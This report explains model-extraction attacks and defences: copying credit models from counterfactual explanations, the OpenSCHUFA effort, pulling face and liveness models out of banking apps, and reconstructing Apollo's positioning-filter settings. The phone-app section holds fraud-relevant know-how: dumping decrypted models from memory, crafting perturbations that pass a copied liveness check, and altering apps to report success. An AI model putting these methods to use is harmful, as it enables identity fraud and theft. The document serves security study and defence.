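The Austrian expert wanted the formula, which the SAFE Finance Blog, from a research institute in Frankfurt, calls a global explanation because it covers every decision. A counterfactual explains only one person's result. But for a linear model, the two can reveal the same information.

Suppose a lender uses the two-input model from the clinic example:

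*z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5

Here *x*₁ is the applicant's income above £20,000 and *x*₂ is their debt, both in units of £10,000. The lender approves anyone with a *z* of at least 0. An applicant earning £20,000 with £30,000 of debt is at (0, 3) and has a *z* of −2.5, so the lender refuses. The nearest approved point is (1, 2.5), so the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved them with £10,000 more income and £5,000 less debt.

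The copier then works in three steps:

1. The copier subtracts the first point from the second, which gives (1, −0.5). The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, and the weights of a linear model also point at a right angle to its boundary. The weights must therefore be in the ratio 1 to −0.5.
2. The copier writes the boundary as *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + *c* = 0 and puts in the approved point, which lies on it. This gives 1 − 1.25 + *c* = 0, so *c* is 0.25.
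3. The copier doubles everything to get 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 = 0, which is the lender's boundary.

The copier now knows that the lender accepts up to £5,000 of debt from someone earning £20,000, and £2,000 more for each extra £1,000 of income. The copy will make the same decision as the original about every applicant. It won't give the same probabilities, because doubling all the numbers in the formula changes the probabilities but not the boundary. A single confidence score would be enough to correct them. The original gives the refused applicant a probability of 0.076, which corresponds to a *z* of −2.5, while the copier's formula gives −1.25, so its numbers need doubling.

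The same method needs only one explanation even with 23 features, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed roughly 2,050 hard labels on average.

Real explanations often help the copier less. A lender may suggest changing only one thing, such as earning £12,500 more. That gives one point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction, so the copier needs a second explanation, such as owing £25,000 less. A model with 23 features would take 23 such explanations. The lender may also measure distance in other units, which the copier has to know or guess.

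Explanations often go slightly past the boundary, which also complicates copying. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) get around this by submitting the explanation as a new application and asking what would reverse the approval. Suppose the lender's explanations always go far enough to reach a *z* of 0.5 or −0.5. The refused applicant is told about (1.2, 2.4), and the copier submits that point and receives (0.8, 2.6). Their midpoint, (1, 2.5), is exactly on the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair always recovers the decisions of a linear model.

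### What the experiments found

For more complicated models, the copier has to train a thief model on the explanations. Aïvodji and colleagues proposed an early method in 2020 that treats each query and its counterfactual as ordinary training examples. This works badly with few queries, because training tends to place the boundary midway between examples with different labels, while the real boundary is right next to the counterfactual.

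The loan example shows how much this matters. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over incomes from £20,000 to £60,000 and debts from nothing to £40,000, and the copier has seen only the one refusal:

| What the copier uses | What the copy does | Agreement with the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal alone | Refuses everyone | 19% |
| The refusal and its counterfactual as ordinary examples | Draws its line halfway between them | 89% |
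| The counterfactual as the nearest point on the boundary | Draws the lender's own line | 100% |

With the halfway line, the copy would let someone earning £20,000 have £17,500 of debt instead of £5,000.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on neural networks trained on five data sets: two artificial, one of house prices, and two from lending. One lending data set, Give Me Some Credit, records whether borrowers ran into financial trouble within two years. The team used about 20,000 of its records, half of them from borrowers who ran into trouble. The other had about 10,500 records of people with credit secured on their homes. The team set aside a quarter of each data set for queries, which came to about 5,000 and 2,600 records for the two lending data sets, and used only part of those. It repeated each test 100 times and averaged the agreement.

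Copies made using explanations agreed with the original model more often than copies made using only its decisions. With few queries, training on pairs of counterfactuals gave the highest agreement on all five data sets. Its results also varied less between runs. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, also reports that explanations reduce the number of queries needed.

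These tests favored the copier. The queries came from the same data set as the victim's training records, and in the main tests the copy had the victim's architecture. The interface also explained approvals, which lenders rarely do. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) removed that last advantage by using explanations of refusals only. Its copy has to approve each counterfactual but doesn't have to score it highly, as it would an ordinary approved applicant, and this keeps the copy's boundary close to the counterfactual. On four real data sets, two of them about credit, copies made this way agreed with the original more often than copies made with Aïvodji's method. So explaining only refusals doesn't protect a lender's model.

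Dissanayake and Dutta also worked out how fast such copying can improve. If the boundary is curved and the approved region has no dents, each explained refusal gives the copier a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point. With enough of them, the copier can enclose the approved region. For *n* explained refusals and *d* features, the share of applicants on which the two models disagree shrinks roughly as

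disagreement ∝ *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1))

At that rate, halving the disagreement takes twice as many explanations with three features, about 23 times as many with ten, and 2,048 times as many with 23. This assumes that applicants are spread evenly over all possible values. Real applicants cluster, so a copier might make a good enough copy with far fewer explanations. But the contrast with the linear case is large, so lenders with simple scorecards have the most to lose from precise explanations.

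A copier also needs to get the explanations. Submitting thousands of made-up loan applications to collect them would usually be fraud, and each one may leave a record with a credit bureau. Dissanayake and Dutta point out an honest use for the technique, in which people pool their results so that others can estimate their chances before applying, since an application can lower a credit score.

### Defences, and whether the explanation stays true

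*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) notes that the usual defence, making the model's output worse, would here mean giving applicants worse explanations. The suggested change might not always reverse the decision, or it might be bigger than necessary. The first fault is more serious because it makes the explanation false, not just less useful.

The loan example shows the difference. The applicant has an income of £20,000 and £30,000 of debt:

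| What the lender tells the applicant | Is it true? | What a copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 more income and £5,000 less debt (exact) | Yes | The whole boundary |
| £8,000 more income and £3,000 less debt (random noise) | No, the model would refuse again | A misleading boundary |
| £15,000 more income and £5,000 less debt (rounded up) | Yes, but the applicant needs only £10,000 more | One approved point, and the wrong ratio of weights |
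| £12,500 more income (one change only) | Yes | One point on the boundary |
| Too much debt for the income (no figures) | Yes | Which features matter |

Adding random noise to explanations is a poor choice for a lender, because an applicant could spend two years following the advice and be refused again. It would probably also be unlawful in the EU, where the Court of Justice requires companies to explain the principles they "actually applied". CK's complaint was partly that the explanation didn't match the decision.

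Rounding is a better choice if the lender always rounds towards approval and checks the result against the model. The Court suggested telling people how a change would have affected the result, and it didn't require the smallest change. A copier who collects many rounded explanations can still narrow down the boundary, so rounding slows copying without preventing it. Lenders would also have to keep the rounding modest, because asking for far more than necessary may put people off applying again.

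The watermarking paper proposes marking the explanations so that the lender can recognise a model trained on them. The marked explanations stay close to the originals, but even a small shift can move a point back across the decision boundary, so the lender should still check that each one reverses the decision.

Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. Ezzeddine (2024) warns in *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* that some methods return a real person's record as the counterfactual, so a refused applicant might receive the finances of a successful one. Counterfactuals also make membership inference more effective, according to work cited in *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of copying models trained on tabular data. Ezzeddine proposes adding differential privacy to the counterfactual generator, which would protect the people in the data but not the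 model.

### Trying to reconstruct the SCHUFA score

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, nearly every adult in Germany, and landlords, banks and phone companies use its credit scores. In 2018 the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, two groups that campaign for openness, ran a project called OpenSCHUFA to work out how it calculated them. The formula was a trade secret, and the project tried to reconstruct it by "reverse engineering", according to Opendata.ch's *A web app for data donation in a project on credit scoring*.

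The organisers couldn't submit invented profiles to SCHUFA and record the scores, so they asked the public to request their own files and donate them. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported that people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests through the project but donated only about 3,000 records. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA gave people much less data than before, and the project could no longer use new donations.

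The records suggested that age, sex and frequent moves affected the score, and that some people without negative entries had poor scores. For almost a quarter of donors, SCHUFA held at most three pieces of information. The project couldn't establish how much each factor counted or whether SCHUFA combined them, and it hadn't deciphered the formula when it published these results. Its claim that poor scores for people without debts show an error-prone algorithm is weak, because a score predicts future payment and someone with no missed payments can still be a higher risk than average. The donors were also volunteers, so they may not have been typical.

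Copying the formula from 3,000 records would work only if the formula was linear and the copier knew every person's value on every criterion. The old calculation used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, and a linear formula of that size can be solved with as few as 251 records. But the donated files listed stored facts, such as accounts and loans, rather than those values, and SCHUFA also used several versions of its scores at once. BIIA (2025), a trade association for business information companies, reports that companies saw a different score from the basic one consumers received, so even a perfect copy of the basic score would not have reproduced the one companies used.

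### SCHUFA publishes its formula

*Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that SCHUFA replaced its basic score in March 2026 with one that people can calculate themselves. SCHUFA explains that the new score adds up points for twelve criteria, giving a total between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies now see the same number. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

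Many people still found the new score hard to follow. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analysed complaints to advice centres between March and May 2026. People reported that their ratings had fallen although their finances hadn't changed, and that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general information. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts had a score of 695. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are, but they do support the Court of Justice's view that a formula isn't the same as an explanation.

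From 20 November 2026, German law will require every company that produces such scores to disclose more about them. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which implements an EU directive on consumer credit, adds the new scoring rules to the country's data protection act. People will be able to ask for the criteria used, the relative weights of those that most affect their score, how informative the score is, and who received it. The law also bans the use of age and sex, two of the factors that OpenSCHUFA suspected, as well as names, addresses, social media data and payments into and out of bank accounts.

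A lender that has to reveal its most important weights on request can't rely on secrecy to protect a simple scorecard. This matters less commercially if the company also has data its rivals lack. A rival could easily copy SCHUFA's twelve criteria but couldn't score anyone without the records behind them, which come from more than 10,000 companies and were probably always worth more than the formula. A lender that gets its data from the applicant's own form has no such advantage, so it has more reason to protect its model. Banks also combine the SCHUFA score with other information, and the models they use for that are still worth copying.

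When a scoring formula is public, people can adjust their behaviour to it, and vzbv reports that some felt pressure to avoid switching providers in case it lowered their score. If enough people do this, the criteria may become less useful for predicting who will pay. A public formula also makes it easier to infer facts about individuals, as with the warfarin model. Someone who knows a tenant's total and their points on eleven of the twelve criteria can find the twelfth by subtraction. Few landlords know that much, but a bank that already holds most of a customer's records might.

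## Identity-check models copied out of banking and payment apps

A lender can keep its scoring formula on its own servers and choose how much to reveal. But many banking, loan and payment apps put other models on the customer's phone, such as those that match a face to an identity card, check that a live person is in front of the camera, or read a bank card. Anyone who installs such an app has the model's file. In a large 2020 study, 41% of the Android apps that carried their own models hadn't encrypted them, and simple tools often recovered the encrypted ones too. Later work has found little sign of improvement.

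### Why the model is on the phone

A liveness check analyses a few seconds of video to tell a person from a photograph or a screen held up to the camera. The user needs instant feedback, such as being told to move closer, which a phone can give without waiting for a network. If the app instead uploaded a three-second clip recorded at 2 megabits per second, sending the 6 megabits would take 0.6 seconds at 10 megabits per second and 6 seconds at 1 megabit per second.

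Running the model on the phone also saves the company server costs and lets the video stay with the customer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that rules in finance and healthcare typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. A bank can still upload a face video if it has a legal basis and protects the data.

The drawback is that the company loses control of the file. People can take administrator control of their own phones, which lets them read every app's files and memory. Unlike the attacker who queried the gallbladder-cancer classifier, someone who copies a model's file gets every parameter, so the copy agrees with the original on every input. The files are also small. One liveness model, from an app with 300 million downloads, was 160 kilobytes.

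### What a search of 46,753 apps found

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their program unpacked each app, looked for model files, and tested whether each file was encrypted by measuring its entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the file's bytes with the value *i*. A byte has 256 possible values, so the entropy is 8 if all of them are equally common, as they nearly are in an encrypted file. The team counted a model as encrypted if its entropy was above 7.99. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

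The program found 1,468 apps with models, and 602 of them (41%) had no encryption. The share was 74% on Google Play and 37% in the Chinese stores. The true number of apps with models is probably higher, because the program missed 30 of 219 known examples in a test.

The team then tried to recover models from about a tenth of the 866 apps that used encryption. An app has to decrypt a model before running it, so the team used Frida, a free tool that inserts code into a running app, to copy the decrypted version from memory. They limited themselves to two hours per app. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps in which they could start the model, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). Developers often buy the same models from suppliers, so copies of the recovered models also appeared in other apps, 347 in all.

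The 62% isn't an estimate for all encrypted apps, because the team favoured popular models and couldn't start the model in most of the apps it tried. Many of the apps it couldn't test were loan or banking apps that required a local bank account before running the face check. This requirement would be much less of an obstacle to a fraudster who already had an account.

Sun and colleagues found 82 apps in the app stores' finance categories that contained models, and more than 100 apps that used models for banking or loans. They didn't report how many of these apps encrypted their models, so the share of unprotected finance apps is unknown. One peer-to-peer loan app used an identity-card reader and a liveness check from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. The developers had encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted the archive, but the researchers still found a decrypted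 model from the card reader in the phone's memory.

The team estimated that a thief would save $772,040 by not having to build a face model: $9,000 for labelling 750,000 images, $38,040 for a year of cloud storage and computing, and $725,000 for five engineers' salaries. Salaries make up 94% of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed number of engineers. The paper also mentions losses of millions of dollars, which depend on how many customers the owner loses, and calls its own financial analysis subjective. The licence prices are more concrete. Face++, another Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. The team found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies, which suggests that some companies were using licences illegally.

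### Has protection improved?

More recent papers rely on the 2020 results. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect language models on phones, cites them to show that most apps leave their models unprotected. *THEMIS* (2025) relies on earlier studies for the same point. The claim may still be true, but these papers repeat an old measurement.

Newer evidence indicates that extraction still works. *DEMISTIFY*, a 2024 study, tested a tool that extracts and reuses models. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%), and the study concluded that developers' protections were still insufficient. Another tool, THEMIS, adds a watermark to a model already inside an app, which requires getting past whatever protects the model. A 2026 survey of the security of AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, reported that THEMIS succeeded with 327 of 403 Google Play apps. These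 samples cover apps of all kinds, so banking apps may be better protected than average.

Phone software from the largest companies has the same weakness. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered a model from SafetyCore, Google's Android component for detecting sensitive images, by analysing the stored files. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) collected the models built into Apple's operating systems from firmware files and a jailbroken device (one with Apple's restrictions removed). Extracting Apple's models is harder than unpacking an Android app, but a motivated criminal could do it.

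### How a copied fraud check causes a second loss

The owner of a copied diagnostic model mainly loses the money invested in it. Criminals who copy a fraud check can also practise fooling it in private and use its parameters to work out which small changes to an image would make it accept a fake.

Suppose a simple liveness model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A fake photograph scores −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability that the person is live. Someone with the weights knows whether making each pixel brighter or darker raises the score. If the average weight has a size of 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction adds

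10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

to the score. The score is now 3, and the probability is 95%, although each pixel has changed by only 1% of its range. Real face models aren't linear, so an attacker has to recalculate the best direction after each small step, but the principle is the same.

An attacker may not need an app's exact model, because many developers start from a public model and train it further. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identifies the public model and uses it to design misleading inputs, which fooled 38 of 53 real Android apps. They consider attacks that depend on controlling a model's input less practical on phones, because the user normally controls the camera. In identity fraud, however, the attacker is the user and has that control.

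Sun and colleagues argued that fraudsters could use leaked models to apply for loans in other people's names. They didn't test this, and lenders usually make other checks. The risk is greater when many apps share a model. One SenseTime liveness model was in 81 apps, so an attacker who learned to fool it could try the same method on all of them.

In some apps, a fraudster wouldn't need to study the model. If the phone decides whether the person is live and the bank's server accepts that answer, the fraudster can alter the app so that it always reports success. A copy of the phone's model is most useful when the server repeats the check with the same model, so using a different model on the server would make the copy less useful.

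### Comparing the defences

File encryption prevents a thief from reading the model simply by unpacking the app. Decryption takes very little time. A phone that decrypts 1 gigabyte per second would need about 20 milliseconds for the largest model that Sun and colleagues recovered, which was 20 megabytes.

Some apps go further and never store the decrypted model. They decrypt it only in memory or download it each time. *Breaking SafetyCore* explains that this isn't enough because most of the software that runs models on phones is open source, so an attacker can find the function that loads a model and copy the model as it passes through.

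Other methods make a copied model harder to use. ModelObfuscator disguises a model's structure, adding about 1% to its running time and 20% to its memory use. The disguised model still gives the right answers, so a thief can run it without undoing the disguise. MMGuard ties a model to one app by requiring a key derived from that app's digital signature. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. However, the attacker controls the phone on which the checks run, and may be able to remove them.

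A trusted execution environment keeps the model away from the rest of the phone. On most Android phones it uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the system into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own memory. To protect a model this way:

1. The company sends the phone an encrypted model.
2. The secure world decrypts it in protected memory.
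3. The app passes in an image, and the secure world runs the model.
4. The app receives only the answer.

An attacker who takes over Android can't read the model, because Android has no access to the secure world's memory. A physical attack on the chip may still succeed, as one did against a Tesla computer in 2023.

In 2020, Sun and colleagues considered it impractical to run whole models in a phone's secure world, because phones had limited resources and 54% of the apps with models used the graphics processor, which the secure world couldn't easily use. Researchers responded by putting only part of the model in the secure world. ShadowNet, for instance, sends disguised weights to the graphics processor and corrects the results in the secure world. In a simplified version, the true weights are (2, −1) and the input is (3, 1), so the answer is 5. The secure world triples the weights to (6,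 −3), the graphics processor returns 15, and the secure world divides by 3.

The disguise hides the size of the weights but not their direction, since (6, −3) points the same way as (2, −1). An attack called ArrowMatch recovers the private weights by comparing their directions with those in public models the owner may have started from. A defence called ArrowCloak scrambles the directions, which adds 46% to the running time. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported breaking ArrowCloak by using low-rank structure, which means that a large table of numbers can be built from a few basic patterns. A bank that adopts such a method should expect to replace it.

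Running the whole model in the secure world avoids this problem and has become more practical. TZ-LLM does this for language models and lets them use the phone's AI chip. Huang and colleagues report that it lengthens the wait for the first word of a reply by 5.2% to 28.3% and slows the rest by 1.3% to 4.9%. Their test model had eight billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 8 gigabytes, 50,000 times the size of the 160-kilobyte liveness model. An identity check should therefore fit easily. The obstacle is that phones differ in their chips and secure software, and no widely adopted tool lets an ordinary app developer use the secure world on all of them.

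| Defence | Measured or estimated cost | How a thief gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the file | About 20 ms for 20 MB (estimate) | Copies the decrypted model from memory |
| Decrypt only in memory | Similar | Intercepts the model as it loads |
| Tie the model to one app | 449 ms at start-up | Alters the app's checks |
| Protect part of the model | 46% more running time for ArrowCloak | Infers the hidden part from the exposed part |
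| Protect the whole model | Up to 28.3% longer to start replying, in TZ-LLM | Attacks the chip, or copies the model by querying it |
| Keep the model on a server | 0.6 seconds to upload the clip above (estimate) | Copies the model by querying it |

An attacker can query a model more easily on a phone than on a server, where the bank can count the attempts. The app may reveal only whether each image passed, though. But a bank that moves the model to a server has to handle its customers' face videos, and perhaps store them, and people can't change their faces after a breach.

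For most banks, it is probably best to divide the work between the phone and the server. The phone can check that the face is in focus and guide the user, since a model that does this is worth little to a thief. The server can then decide whether the user passes, using a model that never leaves it.

### What financial supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, the supervisory guidance US banks had followed since 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including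 generative ones.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models, for example through decisions based on their outputs. A bank could follow it closely and still leave its models open to copying, and the FDA's main security guidance has the same gap. The parts about monitoring are more useful because they recommend comparing a model's results with actual outcomes, which could reveal that more impostors were passing the identity check after a leak.

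Banks often buy these models, so when one is copied, the supplier loses its investment while the bank and its customers bear the fraud. Under the guidance, a supplier may withhold its code or data, but the bank should still understand how the model works, test it and monitor it. Separate US guidance from 2023 recommends that banks check outside suppliers' information security. A bank could use that review to ask how the supplier protects the model on phones, which other apps use the same file, and how quickly the supplier could replace it.

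The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, payment companies, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to keep data confidential when it is stored, sent or in use. Its detailed rules require firms to encrypt data in use where necessary or, if they can't, to process it in a separate, protected environment. A trusted execution environment fits that description well. But DORA doesn't mention stolen models, and its duties concern the systems a firm uses. It is unclear whether they extend to a model file that the firm has distributed to millions of phones.

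DORA is more specific about suppliers. A firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and those contracts must cover data confidentiality. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect and audit it, and a plan for ending the contract. These rules would normally cover a face-matching supplier, so a European bank can insist on answers that an American bank may have to negotiate for.

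The EU's AI Act generally doesn't require ordinary identity checks to be protected against confidentiality attacks, though it will require this of medical software. This is because the Act's high-risk biometric category excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, and its high-risk category for credit scoring doesn't cover fraud detection.

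## A self-driving car's positioning system reconstructed from 25 seconds of driving

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, released a file containing the module that works out a car's position in Apollo, its self-driving software. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) report in *Play the Imitation Game* that they spent five weeks trying to read the file and failed. They then developed TaskMaster, an attack that reconstructs a positioning module's settings from its behaviour. With 25 seconds of driving data, they copied a textbook module, which they had built themselves, to within centimetres. Their copies of Apollo's module were off by 0.8 to 1 metre on average, too much for a car to drive on, even when the simulated attacker had access to the inside of the car.

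### How a car works out where it is

A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimetres, and no single sensor provides that reliably. Satellite signals slow down in the atmosphere and bounce off buildings. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distances to the car's surroundings, but rain interferes with it. A motion sensor measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, but its small errors add up as the car drives.

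Cars commonly combine these sensors with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeatedly predicts the position, compares the prediction with a measurement and corrects it. Suppose a filter tracks only how far a car has travelled along a straight road:

1. The last estimate was 100 metres. The car is moving at 10 metres a second and a tenth of a second has passed, so the filter predicts 101 metres.
2. The satellite receiver reports 103 metres, 2 metres more than the prediction.
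3. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The share of the gap that it closes is the gain, *K*:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* and *R* are the uncertainties of the prediction and the sensor, expressed as variances (the square of the typical error). If the prediction is typically off by 0.2 metres and the receiver by 0.6, then *P* is 0.04, *R* is 0.36 and *K* is 0.1, which makes the new estimate 101.2 metres.

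The correction also reduces the uncertainty, from 0.04 to 0.036. Before the next prediction, the filter adds a small amount, *Q*, to the uncertainty to account for errors that build up while the car moves. With a *Q* of 0.004, the uncertainty returns to 0.04 and the cycle repeats.

Developers must choose *Q* and *R*, and poor choices make the filter inaccurate. If *R* were 0.04 instead of 0.36, the gain would be 0.5, and the same satellite reading would move the estimate by a metre. If *R* were far too large, good readings would barely change the estimate, and it would drift.

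### Thirteen secret numbers

Apollo's filter tracks 16 numbers instead of one: three for position, three for velocity, four for the direction the car is facing and six for the motion sensor's own drift. It is an error-state Kalman filter, whose equations are available in tutorials. It makes a prediction whenever a motion sensor reading arrives and corrects it whenever a laser or satellite reading arrives.

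The secret is in four matrices, or tables of numbers, that describe the noise. They are *Q* and three versions of *R*, for satellite position, laser position and laser heading. According to Zhang and colleagues, industry partners called these settings their project's top intellectual property. A designer of Apollo's filter told the team that a specialised group took more than six months to tune it.

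Apollo's published error is 0.054 metres, compared with 1.17 and 1.91 metres for two academic systems. These figures compare whole systems, so the matrices may not explain all of the gap. But the gap shows why a competitor might want to start from Apollo's settings.

The four matrices have 252 entries, but the attacker needs to find only 13 numbers. Zhang and colleagues used a standard description of the motion sensor in which *Q* depends on only four noise levels. Each of the three *R* matrices has three unknown numbers, one for each direction of measurement, and zeros elsewhere.

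Reading those numbers out of Baidu's file was harder than copying models from phone apps. The compiled code used instructions that process several values at once, which the team's tools couldn't turn back into readable form. Frida, the tool that had recovered encrypted models from running apps, also failed to find the numbers in memory.

### Adjusting a copy until it agrees

In the one-number example, a copier who sees the prediction (101), the measurement (103) and the corrected estimate (101.2) can calculate that *K* is 0.1, so *R* must be nine times *P*. Each correction removes a tenth of *P* and *Q* puts it back, so *Q* must be a tenth of *P*, and *R* is therefore 90 times *Q*. The copier can't work out the actual values of *Q* and *R* from the positions, because multiplying both by the same number would leave the gain unchanged. But the copier needs only the ratio, because a filter with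 the same ratio produces the same positions.

Apollo's filter has too many interacting parts for this, so TaskMaster searches for the answer gradually:

1. The attacker records about 25 seconds of sensor readings, along with the positions and other values that the car's filter calculates from them. This gives 1,000 data points.
2. The attacker writes a filter with the published equations and fills in starting values for the 13 unknowns.
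3. The attacker runs the recorded readings through this copy in order, with each estimate feeding into the next, and measures the mismatch:

mismatch = log(average squared difference between the copy's estimates and the car's)

4. Because the equations are smooth, the attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each unknown would reduce the mismatch. The attacker adjusts *Q* slightly while holding the *R* values still, then does the reverse.
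5. The attacker repeats this up to 200 times.

The attack adjusts *Q* and the *R* values separately because the sensors produce readings at very different rates. The team's data had about 6.5 laser readings and 50 motion readings for every satellite reading. The team also trained a general-purpose neural network to imitate the filter, but it didn't work well. As with the clinic's risk model, extraction was feasible because the attacker already knew the form of the equations and lacked only the numbers.

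One run took about four hours on a workstation with a single graphics card. The recovered settings were off by 44% on average with 100 data points and by 1.3% with 1,000. Using up to 5,000 points improved the result only slightly.

The 1.3% figure depended on where the search began. When the team started the *R* values at least ten times too high, the average error in the settings rose to 92%. A thief could get around this by running the search from several starting points and keeping the copy that best matches the car, though each extra run would take a few more hours.

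### Three attackers and two victims

Zhang and colleagues considered attackers with different kinds of access to the car. One attacker buys or rents the car and taps the wiring between its computers, which exposes both the sensor readings and the filter's estimates.

Another attacker rides in the car and reads the sensor messages through a USB port, or brings sensors aboard, such as a lidar in a backpack. This attacker can see the steering, throttle and brake commands but not the estimated position, so the attack adds simulated steering and speed controls to the copied filter and compares the resulting commands with the car's. Apollo's steering method doesn't allow the calculation in step 4, so the team substituted the steering method from the Stanford car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

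The remaining attacker follows in another car and estimates everything from outside.

The team ran all three attacks on two filters. The first was the textbook filter, whose settings the researchers knew because they had written it. The second was version 2.5 of Apollo's real filter, which they could run but not see inside. The team fed both filters sensor recordings that a South Korean university had made with a mapping vehicle, and did not attack a real car. They used only five of the 31 recorded trips because neither filter was reliable on the rest.

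The table gives the range of differences between the copy's estimates and the victim's, on trips that the attacker hadn't used to make the copy:

| Attacker | What the attacker observes | Textbook filter | Apollo's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps the wiring | Sensor readings and the filter's estimates | 0.03–0.09 m | 0.37–1.18 m |
| Rides in the car | Sensor readings and driving commands | 0.01–0.04 m | 0.62–1.26 m |
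| Follows in another car | Noisy versions of the passenger's data | 0.58–5.67 m | 1.26–3.07 m |

The claim of centimetre-level accuracy therefore applies only to the textbook filter, which has exactly the structure the attack assumes. Apollo's filter has extra steps that the team couldn't reproduce.

Surprisingly, the passenger did slightly better than the wire-tapper on the textbook filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the controls help by handling noise. Another possible reason is that the simulated passenger had information a real one would have to infer. The attack compared the planned next position included in the controls, as well as the pedal and steering commands, and gave that position by far the most weight.

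The results for the following car are the least realistic, because the researchers simulated its data by adding random errors to the passenger's data. These errors averaged 0.05 to 0.1 on the sensor readings and 0.5 to 1 on the controls' output. A real follower would have to estimate another car's acceleration, laser readings and driving commands from behind, and might do much worse. But the added errors were always positive, so they couldn't cancel out as real errors partly might.

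### How useful is an inaccurate copy?

The table compares the copies with the victim's system, not with the car's true position. For one city trip, the paper gives enough figures to estimate how far the wire-tapper's copy was from the true position. Apollo's estimates were within 0.074 metres of the reference position, and the copy differed from Apollo by 0.95 metres, so the copy must have been wrong by at least 0.88 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

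A thief would therefore have to keep tuning. Zhang and colleagues argue that the copy gives a large head start, because it differed from Apollo's filter by only 0.98 metres on average, while the textbook filter differed by 8.63. On the four trips where both figures exist, the textbook filter's average is 7.6 metres, still a large gap. But an untuned textbook filter is a weak comparison, because the two academic systems reached errors of 1.17 and 1.91 metres without copying anyone, though on different data. The team didn't test how much tuning time the copy would save.

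The stolen settings would also have to suit the thief's own car. The *R* values describe particular sensors, but carmakers often buy these from the same few suppliers. Apollo's filter achieved its 0.074-metre error on a car it hadn't been set up for, but which used the same lidar as Apollo's default car. This suggests that good settings transfer between cars with similar sensors. It also means a rival could have run Baidu's file without reconstructing its contents. The attack would matter more to a company that keeps its file inside its own cars, although the attacker would then have to guess the filter's structure without a test copy.

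### Why query limits can't protect a moving car

A car produces outputs continually just by driving, whereas an online service can count questions and a lender can notice thousands of made-up applications. At the rate in the TaskMaster experiments, a car would generate 5,000 data points, the number of queries used to copy the gallbladder classifier, in about two minutes. A cap of 1,000 data points would therefore stop the car after 25 seconds.

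Monitoring for suspicious queries doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't need to send unusual inputs. The road provides the inputs, and an ordinary trip looks the same whether or not someone is recording it. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing can block the following car's view. A competitor who buys a car and studies it could also argue that this is reverse engineering, which US trade-secret law allows.

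Altering the outputs would make the car less safe. Suppose the owner added random errors of about half a metre, averaging zero over time, to each position. With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, the reported position would put the car outside its lane about 11% of the time. The copier could reduce the effect of the errors by recording for longer, because the average of 1,000 independent errors of that size is typically less than 2 centimetres. The car can't do the same, because it has to act on each position immediately.

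Zhao and colleagues warn that some other defences, such as watermarking a model or disguising its structure, can add delays that are unacceptable in a safety-critical system. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 30 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. A watermark planted during training needn't slow the model, but a car may encounter the triggering inputs on the road. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) proposes a watermark for models that locate objects in images, but assumes the model is in the cloud and outsiders query it over the internet.

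Zhang and colleagues recommend defences that protect the car's internal data instead. Manufacturers could encrypt the messages between the car's computers and install chips that erase the filter's settings when they detect tampering. Encryption would stop the wire-tapper and force the passenger to rely on sensors brought aboard and the car's visible movements. Erasing the settings is riskier because a false alarm on the road would leave the car without accurate positioning, so manufacturers would have to allow it only when the car is parked. Neither measure affects an attacker following in another car.

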